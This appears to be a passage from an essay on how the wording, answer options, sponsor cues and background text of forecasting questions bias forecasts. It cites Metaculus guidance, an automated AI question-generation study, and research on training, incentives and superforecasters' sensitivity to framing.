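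| Background text | Public anger and the senator's prediction | How many earlier bills had such a requirement, and how many became law |

The question now reads: "Before January 1, 2030, will the United States enact a law that requires developers to get federal approval before releasing at least some AI models?"

"When" and "finally" both imply that a law is coming, and "dangerous" expresses a judgment about AI. Adding "if ever" and "never" lets people who doubt a law will pass say so.

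"Rein in" suggests that AI companies are out of control and leaves unclear what would count. "Take significant action on" would remove the suggestion but be just as vague, since one respondent might count a reporting rule and another only a ban. Naming a specific requirement makes the question clear but narrows the event it asks about. Forecasters may also take the chosen requirement as a sign of what the writer expects. Asking about a weaker requirement too, such as mandatory testing, would soften that hint.

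Changing the options removes less of the bias than it seems to. Three of the five options put the law before 2030, so partition dependence raises the probability people report for an early law. If they give a weight of 0.3 to an equal split across the options, someone who believes the chance is 10% would report 25%. A Yes/No version lowers this only to 22%, because it pulls answers towards 50%. A writer who needs an accurate figure could give another random group a different set of options and estimate the remaining bias.

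Respondents can infer what the asker wants from the campaign's name. But removing a name can also remove information. If the staff of the committee drafting the law had asked the question, for example, forecasters would be right to take that into account. Revealing the sponsor after respondents give their forecasts keeps the name from affecting them without hiding who asked. The question should also resolve from the official record of federal laws, since naming the campaign's own tracker would bring the cue back.

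The senator's prediction may reflect what the senator hopes for more than what Congress is likely to do. The record of earlier bills is better evidence, but a writer who expected a law to pass might have picked a different fact, such as rising support in polls. To measure how much the background affects the answers, the writer can leave it out for a random half of the respondents.

Some questions need splitting as well as rewording. titotal proposed splitting LEAP's question about AI progress, and one of the suggested parts was what share of the panel would agree with the expert if progress really is rapid. titotal also noted that nothing after the long scenarios reminded panelists what the question was. Repeating it just above the answer boxes would have taken one line.

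### What question-writing guides cover

Most of the detailed advice that forecasting organisations publish is about making sure everyone will agree on the outcome. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for absolute dates, because a reader years later may not know when "the next ten years" began. It calls for fallback sources when a question is about the facts rather than what one source reports. It also includes a check for whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the resolution criteria. Applying the same check to web addresses would have caught the word "collapse" in the address of the banana question.

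Some of the advice creates cues. For numerical questions, Metaculus tells writers to choose a range wide enough that the true value is very unlikely to fall outside it, "but no wider". A forecaster who knows this rule can use the ends of the range to infer what the writer expects. *how to write forecasting questions* gives the example of a question whose description extrapolates a trend to 34 trillion dollars in 2028. The extrapolation may be useful information, but it also shows every forecaster one person's forecast.

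Precise numbers can mislead too. When Adler had chatbots write questions about the war in Ukraine, Gemini's relied on exact casualty counts being available, and Claude's set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them. A forecaster might take such numbers as a sign that the writer knows the current figures, even though nobody does.

Automated systems now run many of the checks in the guides. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes one that wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Separate AI agents judged each question's overall quality, its ambiguity and whether another agent could resolve it. A fourth forecast the answer to test whether it was too obvious. When a human expert checked 100 of the surviving questions, three had to be cancelled because the data needed to resolve them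 didn't exist, in one case because of a US government shutdown.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% at Metaculus. With only three cases, the true rate could be from 1% to 8%, so the system may be no better than human writers. None of the four agents was assigned to check whether the wording gives away an expected answer, so a question could pass all of them and still use "survive" where "remain in force" would do.

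### Whether training, money or skill protects forecasters

Training makes people better forecasters, but there is little evidence on whether it makes them less sensitive to framing. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course on reasoning and common biases in the US intelligence tournaments. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The course taught several techniques together, so the result doesn't show which ones helped. Trained forecasters could also be more accurate while still reacting to wording as much as before.

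Paying people more for good answers seems to do little to reduce bias. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that test for four common errors, including anchoring and neglect of base rates. Students were offered either no bonus for good answers, the usual laboratory bonus, or one a hundred times larger, worth more than a month's income. The largest bonus made students take 40% longer to answer but improved their performance only slightly or not at all. None of the tasks tested question wording, so the anchoring result is the closest evidence.

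Superforecasters are better than other people at using evidence once they have the numbers. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave them problems that require the odds rule, such as working out which of two jars a plain cookie came from. On that problem, 55% of superforecasters were right, compared with 28% of ordinary forecasters and 28% of students.

In the same surveys, people read statements such as one saying it was "likely" that China would seize a disputed reef, and said what probability each statement conveyed. A consistent reader would give "likely" the same number whatever the event. The event affected superforecasters' readings about as much as everyone else's, although superforecasters gave narrower ranges for what each phrase could mean. Mellers and colleagues also cite studies in which physicians and intelligence professionals showed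 framing effects.

Superforecasters pay more attention to a question's deadline than ordinary forecasters do. In early 2012, tournament researchers randomly assigned forecasters to estimate how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall within either three months or six. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters answered 15% and 24%. If the regime was equally likely to fall in each three-month period, a 40% chance over three months implies 64% over six, and a 15% chance implies 28%. Superforecasters came close to that, but ordinary forecasters hardly adjusted for the deadline. This was an extreme case, and on other questions ordinary forecasters adjusted more, though still too little. Forecasters can therefore go wrong by overlooking a change in wording that changes the event, as well as by reacting to one that doesn't.

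Researchers can also use consistency checks to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. Mellers and colleagues cite studies in which people did logic and probability tasks before forecasting. Giving more weight to those who did well on the tasks made the group's forecasts over 30% more accurate than a simple average. This reduces the influence of careless forecasters, but it won't remove the effect of a cue that sways the consistent ones too.
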